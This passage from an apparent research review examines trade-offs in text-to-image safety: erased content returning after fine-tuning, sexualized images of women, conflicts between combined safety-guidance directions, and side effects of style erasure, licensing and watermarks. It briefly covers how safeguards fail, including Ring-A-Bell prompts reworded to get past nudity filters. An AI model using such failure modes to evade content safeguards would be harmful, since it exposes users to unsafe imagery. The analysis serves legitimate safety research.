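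The researchers' formula does not support their conclusion that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. In the formula, γ is the smallest overlap with C of any direction in S, so if one of those directions is at right angles to C, γ is zero and the formula no longer guarantees resurgence. The analysis still identifies overlap as a plausible cause, and "woman" and "nudity" probably overlap more than Pokémon and "nudity" do.

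The new images in these later changes showed celebrities, fictional characters, objects, harmless scenes and Pokémon, and none of the changes was a debiasing step. Debiasing could carry a greater risk because it changes how the model draws people, and Kim and colleagues report stronger resurgence when the new images are more similar to the erased concept. But a UCE debiasing edit may disturb an erasure less than 1,000 steps of training would, because it changes only the cross-attention matrices. A short update can still be unsafe, since 20 steps were enough to bring back celebrities that MACE had erased. Rewriting the prompt cannot cause this kind of resurgence because it doesn't change the weights.

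Kim and colleagues propose putting the safety training in a separate LoRA add-on, detaching it while fine-tuning the model, and reattaching it afterward. They report that this prevents the model from relearning harmful content without impairing the new task. Developers could also try this when debiasing a model.

### Sexualized pictures of women

Debiasing could also increase unsafe output without undoing any erasure, if the model sexualizes women more often than men.

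Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 sexualized women more than men or nonbinary people. They generated 50 images for each prompt, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman", and used an automatic detector to score how likely each image was to be "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic. The average score was 0.26 for "woman", 0.10 for "person of nonbinary gender", 0.06 for "person" and 0.04 for "man".

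These scores are better evidence of a ranking than of exact rates. The detector's probabilities for its five categories should add up to 1, but for women from Colombia the published averages for just two of them, "sexy" (0.73) and "neutral" (0.51), add up to more than that. Detectors may also flag images of women too readily. Ghosh and Caliskan respond that earlier work found this detector more lenient than human judges, but a detector that is lenient overall can still be stricter with images of women than with images of men.

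Human ratings support the gender difference. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) studied 1,125 prompt-image pairs from DALL·E 2 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Five or six trained raters judged each prompt and each image separately. An image counted as amplifying harm if a larger share of raters found it sexually explicit than found the prompt sexually explicit, which separates what the model added from what the user requested. Images of women were sexualized beyond the prompt significantly more often than images of men (p < 0.001), while violence showed no significant difference. The pairs came from a public contest to find failures, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

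Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including versions modified by users. Prompts for female nudity produced unsafe images 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.6% for male nudity. Part of the gap comes from framing. The models cropped 54% of the male nudes at the waist, but covered or left out the genitals in only 18% of the female ones. Since the prompts requested nudity, these figures show what the models can draw, but are weak evidence of how they respond to a prompt such as "a doctor".

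The difference seems to persist in newer models. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a detector flagged women more often than men in both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, and visual inspection found more exposed skin in images of women whatever adjective the prompt contained. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* notes that female nudity is over-represented among FLUX.1's unsafe images, but gives no count by gender. Kumar and colleagues' tests of Flux, described earlier, found about four times as many detections in the female category as in the male one.

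*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that participants gave higher "not safe for work" ratings to images from negatively worded prompts, regardless of gender. The words that accompany "woman" in a prompt may therefore matter as much as the word itself.

### Conflicting evidence on ethnicity

The evidence on ethnic groups is less consistent. In Ghosh and Caliskan's study, the average "sexy" scores for women from different countries were:

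| Country | Score | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | USA | 0.32 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | Egypt | 0.28 |
| Peru | 0.63 | UK | 0.16 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| India | 0.39 | Japan | 0.13 |

The Latin American scores may be too low because Stable Diffusion blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru as unsafe. The researchers describe the images of Egyptian women as highly sexualized, but those images scored lower than the images of American women.

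Japan is near the bottom of this ranking, although it stood out for nudity when Schramowski and colleagues tested an older version of Stable Diffusion with the prompt "japanese body". So a developer cannot assume that a ranking from one model or type of prompt applies to another.

Schneider and Hagendorff found a different pattern. When prompts asked for nudity or sex without mentioning ethnicity, 41.1% of the images showed white people and 7.9% showed Black people. For gang violence, about a quarter of the images showed Black people, compared with 12.4% across the study. Stable Diffusion 3 was an exception, showing Black people in only 0.42% of its gang violence images. These figures describe who appears when a prompt asks for unsafe content, but to predict the effect of debiasing, a developer needs to know how often images of each group turn out unsafe when the prompt is ordinary.

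Terms for sexual orientation can also lead to sexualized images. Stable Diffusion generated a shirtless man for the prompt "black gay man". When Hao and colleagues replaced the word for race, the images remained about as sexualized, but when they changed the sexual orientation, the images became considerably less so. This is only one prompt, but it suggests testing each identity term that a debiasing tool adds.

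### How a changed gender mix affects the total

Suppose that 2% of a model's images of men and 10% of its images of women are unsafe. If women appear in 10% of the images, the total unsafe share is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

After debiasing raises the women's share to 50%, it is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

The overall rate of unsafe pictures has more than doubled, although pictures of women and men are each as likely to be unsafe as before. To keep the overall rate at 2.8%, the developer would have to reduce the rate for women from 10% to 3.6%.

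The total changes by the increase in women's share multiplied by the gap between the two rates. In this example, which uses an invented gap of 8 percentage points, the total changes by 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation with the block rates from the 2023 Google study of a safety filter, though those rates may include false alarms.

| Rates used | Women | Men | Total with 10% women | Total with 50% women |
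|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Google, gender not specified | 4.8% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Google, matched prompts | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the Google figures, the increase is much smaller, and for matched prompts the total falls. The effect of debiasing therefore depends on the prompts people use. A model might sexualize "a woman" but not "a female surgeon", and then balancing the genders of surgeons would add little unsafe content.

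Safety guidance can reduce sexualization in generated images without eliminating it. Ghosh and Caliskan informally tried Safe Latent Diffusion on prompts whose images had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for "sexy". The new images scored between 0.4 and 0.5, still well above the 0.16 for British women without safety guidance.

### Direct evidence on debiasing and unsafe output

A literature search found no experiment that measured unsafe output before and after a debiasing edit alone. This conflict is therefore an inference from the return of blocked content after other updates and from the sexualized associations.

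The closest test is Gandikota and colleagues' joint UCE edit, described earlier, which reduced nudity more than the nudity edit alone did. This is some evidence against a large conflict, at least for UCE. But the method made all the edits in one calculation, so the test cannot show what happens when debiasing follows an erasure. It also measured nudity on the I2P prompts, not on the professions whose gender balance had changed.

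*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* used one tool on a newer model, FLUX.1, both to block nudity and, in a separate experiment, to balance genders. Across 62 occupations, the unfairness score improved from −0.429 to −0.048, where zero is perfect. But the paper doesn't report how often the debiased version produced unsafe images, which could have been measured by running a nudity detector on those images.

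Researchers could test this directly by taking a model with nudity erased, debiasing one copy, and fine-tuning another on unrelated images for comparison. They would then measure the rate of unsafe images separately for women and men. If debiasing brought back the erased content, the rate would rise for at least one gender. If only the overall rate rose and the rate for each gender stayed the same, the cause would be the changed mix of women and men.

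## Safety directions that cancel one another

Safety guidance doesn't change a model's weights, so it avoids the interference between weight edits. It can still fail when one correction has to steer a picture away from several things at once. In some tests with different kinds of unsafe content, a longer list of things to avoid made the pictures much less safe.

### The correction in Safe Latent Diffusion

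As described earlier, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the method of Schramowski and colleagues, compares noise predictions for the prompt and for a text that lists unsafe concepts. Subtracting the no-text prediction from each gives two directions:

p = ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(none)

u = ε̂(unsafe) − ε̂(none)

The prompt pulls the picture along p, and the unsafe text would pull it along u. In these terms, SLD's formula is

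ε̂(none) + s · (p − μu)

where μ sets the strength of the correction separately for each number in the latent. If ε̂(prompt) exceeds ε̂(unsafe) by a threshold λ or more, μ is zero. Otherwise,

μ = min(1, S · |ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(unsafe)|)

with S between 200 at the weakest setting and 5,000 at the strongest. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap, and Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, write it with "min". At the strongest setting, μ is 1 almost everywhere. Apart from a momentum term, which carries over part of the earlier corrections, SLD then simply replaces p with p − u.

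The unsafe text is a list of 20 concepts, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty". The network turns this list into one direction, although "nudity" and "vandalism" would change an image in different ways.

An example with two numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a prompt asks for sexual content and nothing else, so that p = (1, 0), where the first number measures sexual content. The direction for sexual content is also (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves zero. Now suppose the developer wants to block hateful images too, and u becomes the average of the two directions. The result depends on where the "hate" direction points:

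| "Hate" direction | Sexual content left after correcting for hate alone | Sexual content left after correcting for the average |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), at right angles | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), partly opposed | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 0), directly opposed | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a model averages two safety corrections, one for hate and one for sexual content. If the corrections are at right angles, each keeps half its strength. If they are directly opposed, they cancel out, and correcting for hate alone can increase sexual content, because moving away from one means moving toward the other. Averaging is a simplification, since Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) encodes its list of unsafe concepts as one text, but it shows what could go wrong.

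### Testing one category at a time

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, call this problem "harmful conflict". They distinguish misalignment, where the correction is for the wrong category, from averaging, where combining categories weakens the correction for each.

SLD was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones from T2VSafetyBench, a test set made for video generators. NudeNet checked the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16, a classifier for a wide range of inappropriate content, checked those from the violent prompts. The table shows the percentage of images flagged as harmful and the change from no guidance in percentage points.

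| Categories in the correction | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Change, sexual | Change, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | −64.0 | −26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | −7.8 | −46.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | +5.2 | −18.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 | −2.6 | −34.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | −61.4 | −32.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | −18.4 | −39.2 |

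The published table gives the change for hate and sexual content as −64.1, but the rates themselves give −61.4.

On sexual prompts, correcting for sexual content alone left only 3.2% of images harmful. Correcting for all categories made harmful images 15 times as common. Adding only "hate" raised the rate much less, to 5.8%. The increase when SLD corrected for hate alone is less certain, because with 500 images in each group, a difference of 5.2 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

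For violent prompts, by contrast, every correction helped, and even the one for sexual content halved the harmful rate. Correcting for violence alone worked best, followed by correcting for all categories together. SLD's word list may explain part of this difference, because at least eight of its 20 concepts concern violence or injury, while only "sexual" and "nudity" clearly concern sex. The classifiers also differ. Q16 flags many kinds of disturbing content, so any correction that makes a picture more pleasant could lower its score.

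The choice of prompts also matters. On the sexual prompts in I2P, which rarely contain open requests for unsafe content, Schramowski and colleagues cut the share of inappropriate images from 35% to 6% by using the full list at the strongest setting. But they counted only exposed genitalia as nudity, so their definition may explain part of the contrast.

### Other word lists, methods and models

Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with two other word lists, with Stable Diffusion 3, and with a different method called SAFREE. SAFREE works on the prompt before generation begins, by removing the part of its embedding that lies among the directions of unsafe words. These are the harmful rates on sexual prompts, in percent:

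| Test | No guidance | Hate | Sexual content | Both | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, seven category names | 67.2 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 42.9 |
| SLD, 42 detailed terms | 67.2 | 67.4 | 2.8 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | 67.2 | 72.6 | 32.6 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

Averaging weakened the correction every time. The increase under "hate" was less consistent, almost vanishing with the detailed terms and becoming a slight decrease on Stable Diffusion 3. A developer can therefore expect the wrong correction to be nearly useless on sexual prompts, but not necessarily to increase harmful output. On violent prompts, using all categories instead of violence alone raised the harmful rate by only 1.2 to 7.8 points across the five tests.

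### Dilution or cancellation

It is harder to tell whether the directions oppose each other or only dilute each other. Xiang and colleagues plotted each category's direction after compressing it to three dimensions, and some arrows pointed in opposite ways, but such a plot leaves out most of the information. They also calculated how much of each category's direction the combined direction retains, and found a notably low value for sexual content. Their formula reduces to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If seven equally long directions were all at right angles, their average would have a cosine of 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 with each of them. Dilution alone would therefore produce a low value, and only a negative one would show opposition.

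*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) used word embeddings of 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories to measure how much the categories overlapped. They overlapped about as little as unrelated harmless topics did, and much less than groups of dog breeds. This result also fits dilution, but the measure cannot detect opposition, so it does not rule out some cancellation.

*SEGA* (2023), which introduced a related way of steering images, describes its directions as "largely isolated". That isolation would keep one direction from interfering with another when each has its own correction, but it would not prevent dilution when several directions have to share a single correction.

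A developer could offset dilution with a stronger correction, but no amount of strength restores directions that have canceled out. SLD has little room to strengthen its correction, since μ cannot exceed 1. Stronger settings also alter the pictures more. In Yu and Moon's tests on I2P, going from the weakest setting to the strongest lowered the unsafe rate from 19.5% to 10.0% but raised LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.56. On ordinary captions, FID worsened from 20.65 to 33.85. Yu and Moon also point out that, below the cap, μ grows with the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one, so the correction can be weakest where the two are most alike. Some of SLD's failures may come from this rather than from combining categories.

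A single direction for many categories can work if researchers train it for that purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, trained one "safe" vector on the same 20 concepts that SLD uses and added it to the prompt's embedding. The vector reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 40% to 12%, while SLD at medium strength reduced it to 19%.

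### CASG: one category at each step

Xiang and colleagues' remedy is Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG). Combined with SLD, it repeats these operations at every step of generation:

1. The network predicts the noise for each of the seven categories separately, which gives seven unsafe directions.
2. The program calculates the cosine between each of these and the prompt's direction p.
3. It selects the category with the highest cosine and applies SLD's correction for that category alone.

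In the two-number example, the "sexual content" direction has a cosine of 1 with the prompt and the partly opposed "hate" direction has a cosine of −0.6, so CASG would correct only for sexual content and remove all of it. CASG can change its selection from step to step as the image forms. With SAFREE, CASG instead selects the category whose removal leaves the least of the prompt's embedding.

The next table shows the percentage of images that NudeNet or Q16 flagged on four sets of unsafe prompts.

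| Test set | No guidance | SLD | SLD with CASG | SAFREE | SAFREE with CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2 | 12.7 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 24.2 | 17.5 |
| CoProv2 | 28.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

CASG improved both methods on all four sets. On I2P, it cut SLD's harmful rate by 61.2% for sexual content but by only 1.0% for harassment. This matches the earlier finding that combining all categories weakens SLD most on sexual prompts.

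CASG's largest gain, 15.4 points on T2VSafetyBench, depends partly on the words in SLD's list. When Xiang and colleagues replaced them with synonyms, SLD's harmful rate fell from 25.2% to 14.8% even without CASG, and adding CASG lowered it by another 4.2 points. A developer who already uses SLD could get much of the benefit by testing a few lists.

They also tried using a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the category once from the prompt. This worked almost as well as CASG on T2VSafetyBench (12.3%) but made SLD worse on Unsafe Diffusion (20.1%). The researchers suggest that GPT-4o misclassified ambiguous prompts and that a fixed category cannot be adjusted as the picture changes.

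CASG slows SLD because it adds noise predictions. With seven categories, an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0, and each additional category added about one second. With SAFREE, CASG added almost no time. On ordinary captions, CASG hardly changed image quality with SLD (FID went from 52.11 to 52.00) but worsened it with SAFREE (from 43.78 to 46.25). For unsafe prompts, CASG can also change the image's content considerably, which Xiang and colleagues consider acceptable.

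### Prompts that fall into two categories

A prompt can be both sexual and violent, but CASG corrects for only one category at a time. Suppose p = (1, 0.9), where the second number now measures violence. Correcting for sexual content leaves (0, 0.9), so the violence is unchanged. The average correction leaves (0.5, 0.4). CASG may correct for violence at a later step, but the main shapes in the picture may already have formed by then. Xiang and colleagues did not test such prompts separately.

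Park and colleagues designed their method, CALM, partly for this case. It corrects for up to three categories at once, each with a boundary based on pairs of unsafe and harmless words such as "nudity" and "portrait". CALM changes each word's embedding as little as possible to put it on the safe side of every boundary it crosses. In the example, it would remove both the sexual content and the violence, because each correction keeps its full strength. It then applies a similar correction during the early steps of generation.

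On 379 I2P prompts, some of which involved several categories, CALM reduced the average unsafe rate from 37.8% to 15.9%. The researchers give no separate result for prompts with two categories and did not include CASG in this comparison. In a small test with three samples of 30 prompts, the attack success rate was 6.7% whether CALM corrected for all seven categories or only three. Combining many categories may therefore do little harm if the method doesn't merge them into one direction.

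Park and colleagues tested CASG on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts that an algorithm has reworded to get past safeguards against nudity. CASG lowered SLD's failure rate from 64.6% to 48.1%, but raised SAFREE's from 27.8% to 72.2%, close to the unprotected model's 79.7%. CALM's rate was 7.6%. These results come from the developers of a competing method, who do not explain why SAFREE became so much worse. The garbled wording may have led CASG to select the wrong category. That would fit Xiang and colleagues' own test, in which SAFREE gave no protection against sexual content when it removed only "hate".

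### Demographic and style directions

The experiments so far combine different kinds of unsafe content, so applying their results to fairness or artists' styles is mostly an inference. The one relevant observation comes from Li and colleagues, who also trained vectors for attributes such as "male" and "black". In one set of pictures, they added several of these together with the "safe" vector, which had less effect as the number of other vectors grew. They showed this only in a few examples and did not count unsafe images, so how much the effect weakens is unknown.

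Other results are more encouraging. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) trained separate vectors for gender, age and race, then added them together to produce pictures of doctors with all the chosen attributes. Adding its vectors against sexual content and violence to SLD reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 20% to 16%. But the paper did not measure the effect of combining the demographic vectors with the safety vectors. It also left out vectors for abstract concepts such as "hate", because they improved safety but reduced image quality more.

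A conflict is most likely where a demographic direction overlaps with an unsafe one. In the earlier example, "nudity" was (1, 0) and "woman" was (0.6, 0.8). If a debiasing tool adds the direction for "woman" while safety guidance subtracts the one for "nudity", the combined change is

(0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8)

The push away from nudity has lost 60% of its strength. Steering away from the style of a painter known for nudes would reinforce that push, while steering away from the style of a painter of clothed figures might weaken it. A literature search found no test that combined style and safety directions in this way.

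CASG would not solve such a conflict, because it applies only one correction at a time. That makes sense when only one kind of harm is present, but a developer who wants a balanced mix of people and no nudity needs both corrections in the same image.

SLD mostly improved fairness in the earlier test of prompts such as "japanese body", where it made nudity rates more even across countries. But countries whose prompts produced more nudity before the correction still tended to produce more afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Schramowski and colleagues used the full list of 20 concepts, so correcting for sexual content alone might have reduced the remaining differences further.

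## Suppressing artists' styles and marking outputs

Developers pursue provenance goals by erasing artists' styles, training only on permitted images, and marking outputs as AI-made. Erasing a style changes the model's weights, and training only on permitted images changes its data, so both can also change how the model draws people. Marking outputs should affect this much less, though the effect depends on where the developer puts the mark.

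### Artists nobody asked to remove

When a developer erases one artist's style, the model often loses others too. Wei and colleagues' EMMA benchmark measures this for 40 erased artists. For each one, the researchers used ChatGPT to pick the five most similar artists and added ten others at random. They then generated images with the edited model from prompts such as "a photo in the style of Claude Monet", and used a classifier trained on 129 styles to check whether each image matched the requested style.

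Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, using a benchmark called EraseBench. They erased 15 artists one at a time and used CLIP to check whether the model could still imitate painters with related styles. The table shows how often the classifiers recognized the style of an artist who was not meant to be erased.

| Model | EMMA, similar artists | EMMA, random artists | EraseBench, similar artists |
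|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| MACE | 58.1% | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| UCE | 30.2% | 39.7% | 61.0% |
| CA | 27.7% | 39.5% | – |
| ESD | 20.0% | 31.3% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | – | – | 27.4% |
| Receler | – | – | 22.8% |

In EMMA, ESD removed more than two-thirds of the model's ability to imitate artists similar to the erased one. Much of this loss seems avoidable, since MACE kept almost three times as many of the similar styles and was nearly as effective at erasure. The erased artist's style was absent from 96.4% of images generated for that artist's name after MACE, and from 98.3% after ESD.

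MACE does the least harm to other artists' styles in EMMA, but UCE does the least in EraseBench. The two teams used different classifiers, artists and settings, so a developer shouldn't choose a method from one benchmark alone.

### Why the damage spreads

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, measured how much each of a model's 16 cross-attention components contributes to erasing a concept. They swapped components from an edited model into an unedited one, one at a time. On average, the most important component accounted for 72.4% of the effect for celebrities, 26.2% for objects and 20.9% for artists' styles. A style shows in the brushwork, color and contours of everything in a picture, so an edit has to change more of the model to remove it.

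The researchers also measured how erasing a concept affected 24 others: eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant. If distance made no difference, each group would take a third of the damage. After style erasure, the near group took 34.5% and the far group 32.5%. After object erasure, the figures were 39.4% and 29.4%. The damage from erasing a style spreads almost evenly, so a preserve set of close neighbors would miss most of it.

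Artists' names may also overlap inside the model. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, compared Stable Diffusion's cross-attention outputs for a name with those for a more general term. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 for 50 artistic styles and 0.48 for 50 celebrities. If artists' names are this similar to general terms for art, they are probably fairly similar to one another, so editing one would shift the rest.

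A larger preserve set helps protect other styles, and UCE needed at least 500 preserved artists to keep them almost unchanged. But protecting the concepts most similar to the erased one can weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals such as tigers to the preserve set one by one, images of those animals improved, but the model gradually began generating cats again. Protecting Paul Cézanne's style might likewise bring back some of Van Gogh's.

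It isn't clear what a perfect edit would remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. A painter who requests removal may want close imitations gone too, but removing related styles could also affect painters who made no such request.

Newer methods reduce the damage. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces one called CARE (unrelated to the CARE score for missing people). In its test of erasing Van Gogh's style, the FID for Caravaggio's style was 4.80 with CARE and 6.84 with an earlier method, AdaVD (lower means less damage). CARE also did better on three of the four other styles, but slightly worse on Andy Warhol's. Zhang and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and suppress a style only when a prompt requests it, so other prompts should be unaffected. A product that refuses prompts naming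 living artists has the same advantage.

### Non-Western art and pictures of people

Style erasure would be unfair as well as imprecise if the losses fell mainly on particular traditions or groups. The two benchmarks cannot show whether they do. All 40 artists in EMMA are men, and only Katsushika Hokusai worked outside the Western tradition. The artists in EraseBench are all Western. Amara and colleagues also dropped any concept that image generators consistently struggled to draw, which favors traditions with many training images.

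EraseBench's list of similar artists includes two women, Mary Cassatt and Berthe Morisot, both listed as similar to Edgar Degas. After the researchers erased Degas's style, images in Cassatt's style changed noticeably. If models tend to associate women painters with more famous men, removing the men's styles could remove the women's too. Testing this would require many more women artists.

Erasing an artist's style could also damage a model's images of the traditions that the artist borrowed from. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) evaluates the erasure of Picasso with a list of labels that ChatGPT helped to write. The list includes "African mask" alongside "Guernica" and "Blue Period". Picasso drew on African sculpture, so an edit that removed everything associated with him might also degrade images of African masks. The list only suggests this risk and doesn't show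 that any such images got worse.

Automatic judges might miss such losses. *HanMoVLM* (2026), a paper on evaluating Chinese painting, reports that existing vision-language models have trouble understanding non-Western art. A better test could build on *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of 300 cultural artifacts in six areas, including art, fashion and people. Developers could run it before and after a style edit and compare the damage across cultures.

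For pictures of people, style erasure changed EMMA's bias scores only slightly. The gender score, where higher means more male, rose from 0.005 to 0.010 with MACE and 0.009 with UCE, and fell to 0.000 with CA. ESD raised it similarly to MACE and UCE. The score for White and Black people rose from 0.031 to 0.037 with MACE and 0.035 with UCE, but fell with ESD. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. The ten styles in this part of the test also all came from Western movements.

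Erasing a person's identity shows more clearly how erasure could harm a group. Chatthee and colleagues warn that carelessly erasing Barack Obama might also suppress the concepts "African American" and "man", and so damage pictures of Will Smith. Their example illustrates the risk but does not measure losses by group. Erasing the style of a painter known for portraits of one community could cause the same problem.

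On content restriction, the joint UCE edit is more encouraging, since adding styles and professions did not weaken its removal of nudity.

### Copyright and biased data

Developers can avoid having to erase some artists' styles by training on those artists' work only with permission. But Levendowski (2018) argues in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that copyright can make AI systems less fair.

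AI developers need large numbers of works, many of them under copyright. A large company can collect material from its own users or pay for access, as IBM did in a $50 million cancer research partnership. Others use works that are easy to obtain and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, which Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data".

Her main example is the Enron emails, 1.6 million messages from a collapsed Texas energy company that a US regulator put online in 2003. Copyright still covers some of them, but former employees are very unlikely to sue. The emails became a standard training set, although Enron's staff did not represent the wider population in region, income, race or gender.

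Levendowski expects similar problems with public-domain works and works under Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. US copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a collection of public-domain pictures will contain many old ones. Training a model on that collection might expose it to very few pictures of women judges.

Copyright can also make existing bias harder to correct. Suppose a journalist discovers that the leading face-detection systems often fail on Asian women. A new company might want to build a fairer system, but it could not gather or buy as much data as its established competitors. Outside researchers also cannot inspect a private dataset for bias or add less biased material to it.

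Levendowski's remedy is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a license. She argues that training an AI system uses works in a highly transformative way and doesn't harm the market for them. Fast Forward Labs, in *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), found her legal analysis persuasive but thought she overstated the benefits. It saw no reason to think, for example, that recent textbooks would be less biased than Wikipedia.

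Experience with image generators supports this objection. *CuRe* describes the web-scraped data behind popular generators as heavily American and European. Stable Diffusion learned from such data, and its pictures of workers still show mostly men. Access to copyrighted images doesn't guarantee fairness. Levendowski's argument depends on whether permitted images are more biased than scraped ones.

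### Models trained on licensed images

According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the CommonCanvas models were trained on about 70 million images with Creative Commons licenses, less than 3% of the number in LAION, the scraped collection used to train Stable Diffusion. In a human evaluation, the largest CommonCanvas model still performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2.

Licensed data can therefore produce good images, but overall quality is a poor guide to who appears in them. To test Levendowski's argument directly, researchers could give both models the same prompts for doctors, judges and other professions, then compare the people in the results.

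The smaller collection could disadvantage rare groups even if its proportions were the same. If a group appeared in one image in a thousand, a collection of 70 million images would include 70,000 pictures of it, while one the size of LAION would include more than two million.

Captions can also carry bias into licensed data. The Creative Commons images lacked suitable captions, so the developers generated synthetic ones. If a captioning model described women in white coats as nurses, a generator trained on those captions would learn that association.

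Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, offer indirect evidence that broader data helps reduce bias. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. General-purpose models became less biased over time, while models tuned for particular art styles showed more bias. The researchers attribute the improvement to larger datasets, but also to better architectures and more careful curation.

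The study's definition of bias is very different from a gender count, however. Each model drew 100 random objects, three times each, and the measures included unrequested objects and failures to draw the requested one. A prompt for an apple that produced a whole tree would count against the model. A model tuned to draw anime may do badly on such a test by design. The study doesn't compare licensed and scraped data, so it provides little evidence about Levendowski's argument.

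Training only on permitted data does not fully achieve the provenance goal either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that a CommonCanvas model trained only on Creative Commons photographs can still generate recognizable images of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The paper includes training images of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. Such images probably exist because people photograph costumes and toys, then license the photographs without owning the characters.

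There is still a good case for licensing, because it lets artists decide whether a company may use their work and can require credit or payment. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, doubts that expanding copyright would secure consent, attribution and compensation for creators. That is an objection to using copyright to achieve these goals, and a developer could offer all three voluntarily.

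Consent also matters to the people in the pictures. Levendowski describes the criticism of a researcher who trained a face-recognition system on YouTube videos of people documenting their gender transitions, without their consent. Training on more images of an under-represented group might make a model fairer while wronging the people in them. A Creative Commons license doesn't solve this, because the photographer, not the person in the photograph, normally grants it.

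An openly licensed collection addresses one of Levendowski's complaints, since outsiders can inspect it and add to it. A developer could check which groups of people are missing and commission pictures of them. The collection would still need a safety filter, because openly licensed images can be explicit, and that filter could remove more images of women than of men.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

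Separate software can add a watermark, usually invisible to people, to the finished picture. Developers can also build the watermark into the generator, either by training the decoder to include it in every picture or by placing a pattern in the starting noise.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the image file that states, for example, which system made the picture and when. The developer's software computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and the record together. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the picture or the record has changed since.

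The table lists how each mark would likely interact with the other goals, inferred from where the mark acts rather than from test results.

| Mark | Effect on fairness and safety | Effect of later edits on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | None, because the picture stays the same | None, if the developer signs the final picture |
| Watermark added to the finished picture | Very small, though it could tip a borderline safety check | None, if the software adds it last |
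| Watermark from the decoder | Small, because the scene has already formed | Probably small for UCE and ESD, which don't change the decoder |
| Watermark in the starting noise | Possible, because the noise helps determine who appears | Possible, because the detector has to estimate the noise from the picture |

A developer can test these predictions by measuring the watermark's detection rate before and after each debiasing or safety edit. To test whether the watermark affects fairness or safety, the developer can generate pictures with and without it and compare gender balance and how often nudity appears.

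Researchers have studied such side effects in machine learning more broadly. *SoK* (2023) surveys unintended interactions between defenses and risks, and *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) examines how to use several defenses together. Some of the watermarking research they cite covers marks that help an owner prove that someone copied a model or dataset. Those marks serve a different purpose from a watermark in every generated picture, so results for one may not apply to the other.

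### Evidence from language models

Watermarks can change safety behavior in language models. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested two kinds on seven models. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. The KGW watermark uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones more likely. A detector reconstructs the division and calculates

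z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

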